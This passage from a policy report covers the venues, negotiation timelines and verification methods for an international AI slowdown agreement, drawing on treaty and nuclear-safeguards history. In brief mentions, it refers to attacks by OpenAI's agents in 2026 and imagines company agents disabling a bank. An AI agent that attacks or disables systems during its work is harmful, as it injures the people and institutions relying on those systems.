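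Negotiators also need to decide which agreement prevails when two conflict. The most powerful priority rule is Article 103 of the UN Charter, which makes members' duties under the Charter override their duties under any other treaty. Most lawyers think this also applies to binding orders of the Security Council. The rule affected Libya in 1992, after the United States and Britain demanded that it hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya argued that a 1971 aviation treaty let it try them at home. The Council ordered Libya to cooperate, and two weeks later the International Court of Justice refused, by eleven votes to five, to grant Libya temporary protection, holding that the Council's order appeared to prevail over the aviation treaty.

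Negotiating a slowdown agreement at the UN would not give it priority over other treaties, because a treaty that the UN sponsors is legally an ordinary treaty. For its limits to have that priority, the Security Council would have to order states to comply. States could then deny chips to a country that broke the limits without violating world trade rules, which allow measures that carry out UN Charter duties on peace and security.

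Without a Council order, the ordinary rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply. If two countries belong to both of the conflicting treaties, the later one normally prevails between them. If one country belongs to both and the other to only one, the treaty they share governs. A member of a slowdown agreement therefore could not use it to excuse breaching a trade deal with a country outside the agreement. The European Union invoked a biosafety treaty in a dispute over genetically modified food, but in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel set that treaty aside because the complaining countries were not parties to it.

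Governments can set a clear rule in advance for which treaty prevails when two conflict. The North American Free Trade Agreement, which took effect in 1994, named three environmental treaties whose trade restrictions would prevail over its own rules. Countries that join a slowdown agreement could add a similar clause to their trade deals, although each partner would have to consent.

Finally, the agreements need compatible withdrawal terms. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long and the remaining parties would need time to respond. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months and make the departing state give up its large chip clusters. If the US–China agreement used the shorter period and the suppliers' agreement the longer one, China could give notice under both at once and be free of the limits eight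 months before it lost its legal claim to chips. A clause ending its supply rights on the day it gave notice of leaving the limits would prevent this.

### The case for a single organisation

Given that list of clauses, a reader may reasonably prefer one organisation with one rulebook. It would have a single set of definitions, and nobody could play it off against a rival. Limits on training and on automated AI research also form a coherent set of issues, and *Fragmentation and the Future* suggests that a well-designed central regime could be beneficial for such a set.

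The boldest version would put frontier development itself under international control. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* calls this an International Monopoly and notes that many scholars and officials preferred it in the early nuclear era. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN an authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production. This would have made inspection simpler. If only the authority could run uranium plants, any other plant would be a violation, whatever its owners intended. An AI monopoly would simplify inspection in the same way, because any large training cluster outside it would be illegal and inspectors would not have to work out what its chips were computing.

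The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan, which would have required it to open its territory and accept punishment without a veto while the United States kept its bombs until the controls worked. China could make nearly the same objection to a monopoly in which American companies supplied the most advanced models. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* also acknowledges the loss of national sovereignty and concludes that it is too soon to tell which kind of regime is most feasible. It warns that major powers have no clear record of restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute, a problem for every plan in this field.

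Dividing the work is untidy, but a stronger objection is that the bodies may depend on one another. Suppose four bodies each have a 90 per cent chance of doing their job, and the slowdown fails if any of them fails. If the chances are independent, all four succeed only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), so a single organisation with a 75 per cent chance would be the better choice. But if the slowdown can survive without the universal treaty and the suppliers' agreement, at least for the first few years, only two bodies have to succeed, and the chance rises to 81 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the US–China limits and the inspections should not depend on anything that takes longer to set up. If a supplier group or a UN treaty then failed, the slowdown would be weaker but would not end.

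### Rival regimes and hollow bodies

Alden and Chan of LSE IDEAS, the London School of Economics' foreign-policy think tank, identify two dangers in current AI governance. The first, which they call the fragmentation risk, is that a system of rules centred on the G7 could compete with a Chinese-led one, splitting technical standards and disrupting the supply chains AI depends on. The second, the hollowness risk, is that new mechanisms such as the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue get too few resources to change anything.

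The risk of fragmentation has grown since 2025, because the United States has launched Pax Silica and China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, and neither country belongs to the other's group. If each group handled supply or membership for its own system, the work might be formally divided but in practice split between two blocs. Linking clauses would not help much, because they bind only the states that accept them. The two governments would have to agree on the core limits before either assigned work to its own group.

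A more ordinary and perhaps likelier failure is that the bodies exist only on paper, since under a plan with four bodies, ministers could announce all of them before anybody has inspected a data centre. Funding is a better sign of intent than announcements. Scher and colleagues propose that members of the Executive Council fund the technical body through compulsory contributions, so the United States and China could not blame poorer countries for an empty budget.

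Alden and Chan expect both dangers to get worse if governments leave out private companies, whose practices often become the standard by default. They want the G20 to bring the blocs together, and they asked its leaders for detailed plans to support the UN's panel and Dialogue. They wrote for the Johannesburg summit, which the United States boycotted.

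## Speed against participation

Dividing the work among several bodies leaves open who should start and how long the others should take to join. A few states could agree on limits soon and admit everyone else later, or most countries could negotiate together from the beginning. The second approach would take longer but give more governments a reason to comply with the agreement. Past agreements give some idea of how long each approach takes, and how much the delay would matter depends on the pace of AI progress.

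### How long earlier agreements took

The table counts talks up to an agreed text, then the wait until that text took effect.

| Agreement | Talks | Wait | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | 10 days, after five years of talks on a complete ban | 11 weeks | 3 negotiated; more than 100 soon signed |
| GATT trade rules, 1947 | 8 months | 2 months, provisionally | 23 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 9 months | 16 months | 24 and the European Community signed at first; now every UN member |
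| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | About 2 years | Not in force after 25 months | 57 and the European Union negotiated |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 2 years 8 months | 7 years 2 months | 84 signed |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 4 years | 11 months | 195 |
| Uruguay round of trade talks, 1994 | 7 years 7 months | 8 months | More than 120 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1992 | 12 years | 4 years 8 months | 130 signed at first |

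The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, according to Cihon and colleagues, who round part-years up. The Council of Europe's AI convention is still waiting for ratifications. The European Union ratified it in May 2026, and Albania became its 21st signatory that June (Council of Europe, 2026), but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no date for its entry into force. After the fifth ratification, a further three months must pass before the convention takes effect, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

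Smaller groups were generally faster. In successive rounds of the same trade talks, 23 countries finished in eight months in 1947, 62 took three years in the 1960s, 102 took six years in the 1970s, and more than 120 took over seven years in the Uruguay round. However, the agenda grew along with the membership. The 1947 talks dealt with tariffs, while the Uruguay round also covered services, patents and a new system for settling disputes.

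Inspection seems to affect how long a treaty takes to negotiate as much as the number of parties does. The three governments that negotiated the 1963 test ban had failed to agree on how many inspections of suspected underground tests to allow each year. They finished in ten days by leaving out underground tests and banning only those in the air, in space or under water, which they could detect from a distance. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed inspectors inside ordinary factories, because many of the same chemicals go into pesticides and nerve gas, and it took twelve years to write. Limits on AI development would raise the same problem in data centres. Two governments negotiating alone would still have to solve it, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took Washington and Moscow six years.

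The test ban also had the usual defects of a small, quick agreement. France and China refused to join, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than before.

### How fast AI is moving

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers give models tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours for public models.

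A three-year negotiation, about as long as Kyoto's, would span ten doublings of models' time horizon at 3.6 months each. If the trend held, the horizon would grow about a thousandfold, from 27 hours to about 27,600 hours, or fourteen years of full-time work. The final text would then cover systems very different from those the delegates had discussed at the start.

The thousandfold figure is very sensitive to the doubling time. The UN's scientific panel gave a range of four to seven months, and doubling every seven months would produce a 35-fold increase in three years. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a 10 per cent error would change the thousandfold increase to either 550-fold or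 2,200-fold. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

There are better reasons to doubt that the trend will continue for three years. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting an answer right. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check automatically. Some of the acceleration also came from companies using a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning, and that share cannot grow for ever.

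METR's update included tasks that depend on judgment, as Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which experiment to run next requires similar judgment, so AI research could be automated unevenly, with people still choosing the direction after machines do most of the work.

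### The shortened forecasts and their critics

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, even the group member with the shortest forecast gave only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

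Most of the change came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself had caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4 per cent. Their simple extrapolations of the new figure gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

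The evidence behind METR's estimate is hard for outsiders to assess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found particularly informative, saying that it could help other developers, and METR says much of it was open to several interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75 per cent.

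Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use by their own staff. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the task length projected from benchmark scores was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and success is harder to define. Critics replied that Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies. Naam notes that Anthropic has not published comparable data.

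A lower starting point would give governments less extra time than this gap suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work improved at the benchmark rate, it would make up the difference in eighteen months. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than projected between June and October. If that continues, governments may have many years. The public evidence is inconclusive, so the chosen venue should work reasonably well whether progress is fast or slow.

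### What a late start costs

Suppose a dangerous capability would arrive in T months without an agreement. Members of an agreement halve their pace of development from month D, and the best developer outside it is L months behind them and does not slow down. Members would then reach the capability T − D months later than they would have done, and the outsider would reach it L months after the original date. The world gains whichever of these is smaller:

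delay = min(T − D, L)

The figures below are invented, except that three months is roughly how far the best Chinese open-weight model trails the leading public ones.

| Agreement | D | L | Delay if T = 24 | Delay if T = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-led club without China | 6 | 3 | 3 months | 3 months |
| United States and China | 12 | 18 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Nearly every country | 60 | No outsiders | None | 60 months |

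If the capability is two years away, the universal agreement comes too late to help, and a deal between the two leading countries is the best of the three. If it is ten years away, the universal agreement is much better. The club acts first but gains little in either case, because Chinese developers soon catch up. In reality, they would probably take longer than in this example.

A small agreement that grows can do better than any of these. In the example, outsiders who keep going at full speed would overtake the United States and China in month 48, three years after the limits take effect. If the outsiders join by then and T is 120, the delay is 108 months. Starting with two countries is therefore a good plan only if they use those years to bring in the rest.

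The AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in only about a year. If that is right, even a US–China deal reached in twelve months would come too late unless the industry paused first, as Lifland and colleagues want.

### Breadth and depth in the climate treaties

Agreements with more members usually have weaker rules, as the two main climate agreements show. The Kyoto Protocol, the more demanding of the two, set binding targets for richer countries. It could take effect only when 55 states had ratified it, including richer countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States, with 36 per cent, rejected it in 2001. Russia, with 17 per cent, could then decide whether the protocol took effect. It ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

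In Paris, negotiators accepted weaker rules to include everyone. Each country chooses its own target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years, but faces no penalty for missing one. On the last day, American lawyers noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" set targets for their whole economies, and the negotiators changed the word to "should". This let President Obama accept the agreement without the Senate's approval. The United States and China joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later.

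The gain in participation was partly temporary. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, leaving the other countries with the weaker text that negotiators had written to accommodate it. A weak climate pledge still cuts some emissions, but a weak AI pledge from a leading country might do nothing, because its companies could carry on as before and their rivals would feel obliged to keep up.

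Cihon and colleagues suggest that a "critical mass" of the states that matter most could combine strict rules with enough participation. For AI this group is unusually small, consisting of the United States, China and perhaps the main chip-making economies. They also note that the most successful agreements, on trade and ozone, gained members and became stricter over time. But the form of an early agreement tends to persist. The Kyoto Protocol took its targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol, which had taken them from a treaty on air pollution. If the first AI agreement consisted of voluntary national pledges, later negotiators would probably start from that model.

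### Shortening the wait

A treaty can provide for provisional application, which lets governments carry it out while ratification is pending. GATT is the extreme case. Eight countries, including the United States and Britain, began applying it provisionally on 1 January 1948. After plans for a full trade organisation failed, it served as the provisional forum for trade talks, according to the US Trade Representative's *History of the WTO*. It remained provisional until the World Trade Organization replaced it, 47 years after it was first applied.

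Provisional application can cover inspections too. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and promised to apply it immediately. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the convention formally bound Syria.

An American president can also save time by making an executive agreement, which doesn't need the Senate's approval, as Obama did when he accepted the Paris Agreement. Governments can also stop an activity first and negotiate afterwards. In late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests while they discussed a ban. The suspension lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing after preparing in secret, and the United States followed within weeks.

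All of these shortcuts make an agreement easier to leave. For AI, that is probably acceptable if governments use the time to negotiate something firmer. An AI pause without inspectors would be riskier than the 1958 suspension, because other countries could detect most nuclear explosions, while nobody outside a company can detect a training run with the same confidence.

### Whether the venue matters without political will

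A sceptic could argue that the venue matters little, since governments that want a slowdown will find somewhere to agree on one and those that don't will block it anywhere. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge this possibility: "The problem may not be structural, but geopolitical." They add that building a new central body could make matters worse by moving talks away from experienced people. The institutions that run world trade and finance may be powerful mainly because the United States supported them.

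The 1963 test ban supports much of this. Talks among the same three governments had failed for years. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then frightened John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev into wanting a result, and the talks that produced the treaty took only days. A better venue does not explain the change.

But the venue affects what governments can do while political support lasts. The test ban took effect on 10 October 1963. Kennedy was killed six weeks later, and Khrushchev lost power the following October. If the ban had taken as long as the Montreal Protocol, which entered into force 25 months after talks began, both men would have been gone before it took effect, and their successors might have had other priorities. A fast venue is therefore most valuable for a slowdown agreement when political support is likely to be brief. At present the US government does not support a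 slowdown, and choosing a different venue would not change that.

### Waiting for a crisis

Where political will is missing, a disaster may create it. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect lasting rules to come out of disasters, and they compare three cases to see which disasters lead to them. The 2008 financial crisis produced new international rules. The 2017 WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. It led Britain to reform its own crisis response but produced few international rules, because no international body had the authority or a plan ready. COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to few lasting arrangements for handling the next pandemic.

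From these cases Wilkinson and colleagues identify four conditions that make a lasting response more likely:

- nobody can deny what went wrong
- the harm falls on all the major powers about equally
- people accept the authority of technical experts in the field
- institutions for coordinating a response already exist

Many plausible AI accidents would divide governments. If agents from one American company disabled a bank, foreign governments would blame that company, and some would suspect a deliberate attack. Governments would argue about origins and fault, as they did over COVID-19. A financial failure involving several countries' AI systems at once would be more likely to unite them.

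Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a crisis by writing "off-the-shelf" agreements now, with the main obligations settled and optional parts that negotiators can adapt. Governments should also agree in advance on red lines, meaning AI behaviour or uses that would trigger a response, and give national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. Companies would build ways to shut down their systems quickly, and officials would keep private channels open and rehearse with simulated crises. Poorer countries need help to take part so that they don't have to live with rules that others wrote, as states with little influence did in the 2008 financial crisis.

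The paper's best precedent is the 2016 Kigali amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate, to the ozone treaty. An American-led draft existed for years before enough governments supported it, and once they did, the draft helped them agree relatively quickly.

One objection is that an AI crisis may come too late. Lifland and colleagues do not think companies are on course to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and they fear that using an unsafe one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. That mistake might not cause a visible disaster until it is hard to reverse. A smaller accident would leave time to respond but might not frighten people enough to do so. For instance, the attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 helped persuade Amodei but not Trump.

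A crisis can also speed up a race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to spend far more on missiles and space, and after the Cuban crisis the Soviet Union expanded its nuclear forces even as it signed the test ban. Governments would probably respond to a rival's AI attack in the same way.

Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best and do not recommend waiting. Most of the preparation they propose would be just as useful if political support came from an election or a change of mind. Governments backed the Kigali draft for years before it succeeded, whereas the closest equivalent for AI, MIRI's draft agreement, comes from a research organisation.

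## What fragmentation does to verification

A draft agreement kept ready for a crisis would be of little use if nobody could check whether the parties were complying. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that even Amodei, who supports a slowdown, concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable. Researchers who study verification are mostly more hopeful, provided that inspectors can enter data centres, chipmakers open their sales records and governments accept monitoring equipment in sensitive places, but no single venue could arrange all three.

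*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions: whether the AI work a country declares follows the rules, and whether the country is doing any large-scale work it hasn't declared. A company's own records can help answer the first, but only a fairly complete count of the world's AI chips can rule out large-scale undeclared work.

### Finding the chips

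A registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced AI chip from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could already do this for new chips, because so few factories make them. Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments with access to sales and customs records could fill many of these gaps.

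Governments would also declare their data centres. Other countries can use satellite photographs to check part of the list, because a site with about 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment visible from space. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, so countries would still need declarations to learn about smaller sites.

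Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Better methods of distributed training will let many data centres work as one, so the size of any single site will matter less. A chip could answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. Nobody would have to visit, and the owner could keep the exact address private, but this probably requires more secure chips than those now in use.

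On-site inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out a procedure for American export controls in which inspectors compare serial numbers with those exporters reported to the Commerce Department, check that the machines work, and file the results in a shared database. Little of this is harder than what American and Soviet inspectors did at each other's missile factories. The obstacle is permission to enter, which only the host government can grant.

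### Checking what the chips compute

Counting chips does not show whether they were used to train a model or serve customers. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which the operator logs each job, inspectors check the log, and the operator has to show that the unexplained chip-hours would not be enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data centre has 50,000 H100s and the cap on a single run is 10²⁵ operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips perform about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations in thirty days. If inspectors can account for 90 per cent of that work, about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations remain unexplained, too few for a forbidden run. But the unexplained total would pass the cap after two months. To rule out a forbidden run over a whole year, inspectors would have to account for more than 98 per cent of the work.

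Inspectors could check a company's log of computing jobs by re-running some of them on computers that both sides trust not to leak the company's code. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order" and see more promise in limiting how fast data can leave a group of chips. For example, a group of 128 might have fast connections inside it and very slow ones to the outside, so it could be used to run a model for customers but not to train a large model together with other groups. Inspectors would need physical access to the machines but would not have to see any code.

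Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of technical check: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Taps and sensors could work with some chips already in data centres. None of the three is ready to withstand a government determined to break the rules, and Baker and colleagues list a good deal of research that is needed first. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think inspectors could verify rules for data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

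Some of that work has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects from 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm with a stake in the field, is building a pilot that re-runs work from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures along with the successes. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured an H200's electric current to check whether the chip was doing the work its operator had declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for a device that would record the data passing in and out of a cluster in a form both sides could trust, but it is still a schematic.

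The state of these tools affects which limits governments could adopt now. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. A complete shutdown is therefore the easiest limit to verify but the hardest to persuade anyone to accept.

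A 90-day wait before a company uses a new model in its own research is much harder to check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) focuses on detecting unauthorised development and leaves the unauthorised use of finished models to later work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) offers some help. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors would have a limited number of machines and experts to watch. As AI does more of the research, more of that work will also run on chips that monitors could cover.

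### Evidence from people

People can report breaches that monitoring equipment misses. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple, and governments have used both in other fields. The value of both depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. An engineer in California can go to a journalist or a court, while one in China would take a much greater personal risk. An agreement could require governments to protect anyone who reports a breach to the inspectors, but that protection would be difficult to enforce inside a closed political system.

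Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's consent. But they often cannot share it because that would reveal their sources, and other governments may reasonably suspect them of exaggerating.

Companies may also let outsiders work among their staff. In September 2026, after several company leaders had called for this, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask that evaluators control their own reports, have no other significant business with the companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also ask each company to admit several evaluating organisations and let them publish their disagreements. These are sensible terms for keeping evaluators independent of a company, but Washington and Beijing would also want evaluators to be independent of each other's governments,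 which would require stricter terms.

### Which venue could get the access

| Method | State in late 2026 | Access it needs | Venue best placed to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Usable for new chips; incomplete for old ones | Factory and sales records | Club of chip-making states |
| Declared data centres | Usable | A list from each government, plus satellite photographs | US–China agreement first, then a treaty open to all |
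| On-site inspection | Usable | Right of entry | US–China agreement for the largest sites; a technical agency elsewhere |
| Checks on computation | Pilots and designs | Equipment inside data centres, and sometimes code | US–China agreement, with a jointly staffed technical agency |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable; value uncertain | Legal protection and access to staff | National governments, with an international office to receive reports |
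| Intelligence | Usable; hard to share | No consent | National agencies and their allies |
| Embedded evaluators | Beginning | Companies' internal systems | National governments and their AI institutes |

The OECD could collect company reports and the G20 could endorse common definitions, but neither has inspectors to send into data centres. In July, Fortune reported that AI laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules at the same time.

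Different kinds of evidence are much more useful when somebody can compare them. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements in North Korea did not match what the government had declared about its plutonium. The following February, the agency's board saw American satellite photographs of sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste, and it demanded access. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency couldn't force its way in, but it could show its members why they should worry, because it had both the measurements and the photographs.

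Comparing evidence across bodies can reveal a likely violation that each body would miss alone. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a country is breaking a limit. Three bodies each hold one independent piece of evidence that is four times as likely to appear if the country is breaking the limit as if it is not. Each body alone would raise its estimate to about 17 per cent and would probably not act. A body with all three pieces would multiply the original odds of 1 to 19 by 4³, giving odds of 64 to 19, or about a 77 per cent chance.

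### One training run in two ledgers

The danger is greatest when a rule limits a total. Suppose two blocs each cap training runs at 10²⁷ operations and keep separate ledgers. A company trains one model with 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, using 300,000 H100s in bloc A and 200,000 in bloc B for 87 days, again at 40 per cent of peak speed. Each bloc records only its own share, 9 × 10²⁶ operations in A and 6 × 10²⁶ in B, so the run appears to be under both caps.

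| | Operations recorded | Share of the cap | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A's ledger | 0.9 × 10²⁷ | 90% | Lawful |
| Bloc B's ledger | 0.6 × 10²⁷ | 60% | Lawful |
| Both ledgers together | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 150% | Breach |

Both inspectorates could do their work perfectly and still miss the breach, because each ledger records only part of the run. Harmonising the blocs' rules would not help, since they already have the same cap and counting method, and neither would adding inspectors. A run split across n separate ledgers, each with a cap of C, could reach n × C before any single ledger showed a breach.

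Each bloc could protect itself by halving its own cap. This would forbid a run of 0.8 × 10²⁷ inside one bloc, which the agreement was supposed to allow. A better solution is a joint registry to which both blocs report every run above some smaller size r, under a common label for each model. The most the registry could then miss is

C + (n − 1) × r

because only the parts smaller than r go unreported. If r is 10²⁶, two blocs could miss a total of at most 1.1 × 10²⁷, or 10 per cent over the cap. In the example both parts are above 10²⁶, so the registry would add them up and find the breach.

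The registry would need only a label for the model, the number of operations and the dates, not the model itself, its training data or the location of the chips. But the two blocs would have to agree on when two pieces of work belong to the same model, and each would have to trust that the other was reporting everything.

### Different rules, secrets and repeated inspections

Governments that write limits separately are unlikely to choose the same number. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four published proposals, one of which bans training from 10²⁴ operations, one from 10²⁵ and two from 10²⁷. A run of 10²⁶ would be illegal under two of them and would need a licence under the other two. Only the strictest, MIRI's, sets a separate numerical limit on post-training, the further work that developers do on a model after its main training. If one bloc counted post-training towards its cap and another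 did not, they could disagree about whether the same records showed a breach.

Even an agreed limit causes trouble if the parties measure it differently. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought American estimates were too high, because shock waves passed more easily through the rock under the Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's site. The treaty took effect in 1990, with new rules on measurement. Amodo cites the 1988 experiment as a model. The two governments could likewise measure the same AI training run with both sides' instruments before they rely on the results.

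Secrecy is a bigger barrier between blocs than within one. A government may share information with an ally on the condition that the ally not pass it on, so an export office could know about a suspicious order and be unable to tell the inspectors. Amodo proposes that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check, and withhold models, customer data and everything else unrelated to those claims.

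Unless the blocs recognise each other's certificates, they will need two sets of inspectors, and there may not be enough qualified people for both. Cihon and colleagues observe that separate organisations must each hire their own machine-learning specialists, who are in great demand. AI companies can pay far more than these organisations can, so governments may be able to staff only one inspectorate well.

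### Who declares a breach

Koopmanschap and Barten cover only the technical side of verification and leave open who would run the controls, which findings should trigger a response and who would settle disputes. A single body can answer these questions in its founding text. With several bodies, one inspectorate may report a breach while another finds none, and the accused government will cite the report that suits it.

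The resulting delay is dangerous in itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause during which countries keep acquiring compute. The more compute a country has, the sooner a secret advance would reach the frontier at which the pause began, so other countries have less and less time to respond. In one example, the agreement remains worth supporting only through month 18.9. That figure depends on the paper's assumptions, but the mechanism seems right. A five-year dispute like the one over Russia's cruise missile would take too long for two governments with eighteen months to spare.

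Negotiators could shorten disputes by choosing the procedure in advance. For example, a suspicion from either side might lead to a joint inspection within a week. Experts from both sides would sign one list of measurements, even if they disagreed about what the measurements meant. A cap on new chips would also slow Gan's clock, because less compute would accumulate during the pause.

### How nuclear inspectors share the work

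Nuclear safeguards give the best evidence on whether several inspectorates can share one job. Euratom's members without nuclear weapons signed a joint agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in April 1973, and it took effect in February 1977, seven years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

Euratom keeps the accounts of nuclear material and sends them to the IAEA, whose inspectors can accompany Euratom's and take their own measurements. For years the two bodies disagreed about how much work the IAEA should repeat. In 1992 they agreed to share equipment, train inspectors together and stop assigning two inspectors to work that one could do, but the IAEA kept the right to draw its own conclusions.

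Argentina and Brazil were rivals, which makes them a closer parallel to the United States and China. Both had built uranium-enrichment plants in secret, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 1985 their presidents, both civilians in office after years of military rule, promised to cooperate on nuclear matters, and they later visited each other's enrichment plants. In July 1991 the two countries founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The founding treaty took effect within five months. An agreement among the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA followed in March 1994, more than eight years after the first promise.

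The arrangement has also survived a serious dispute about secrecy. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende, saying it had to protect its technology. Under a compromise, panels still hid the centrifuges, but inspectors could examine the pipes around them and measure the uranium entering and leaving. An AI inspector could similarly measure how much computation a data centre performs without seeing the model.

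Euratom and ABACC, two regional nuclear inspectorates, show that split inspection can work when there is one set of accounts and one body that rules on breaches. Every country reports its nuclear material to the IAEA in a standard form. When material crosses a border, the sender and the receiver both report it, so the IAEA can match the two entries. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity wherever it is. Regional inspectors do much of the routine work, but only the IAEA's board decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement.

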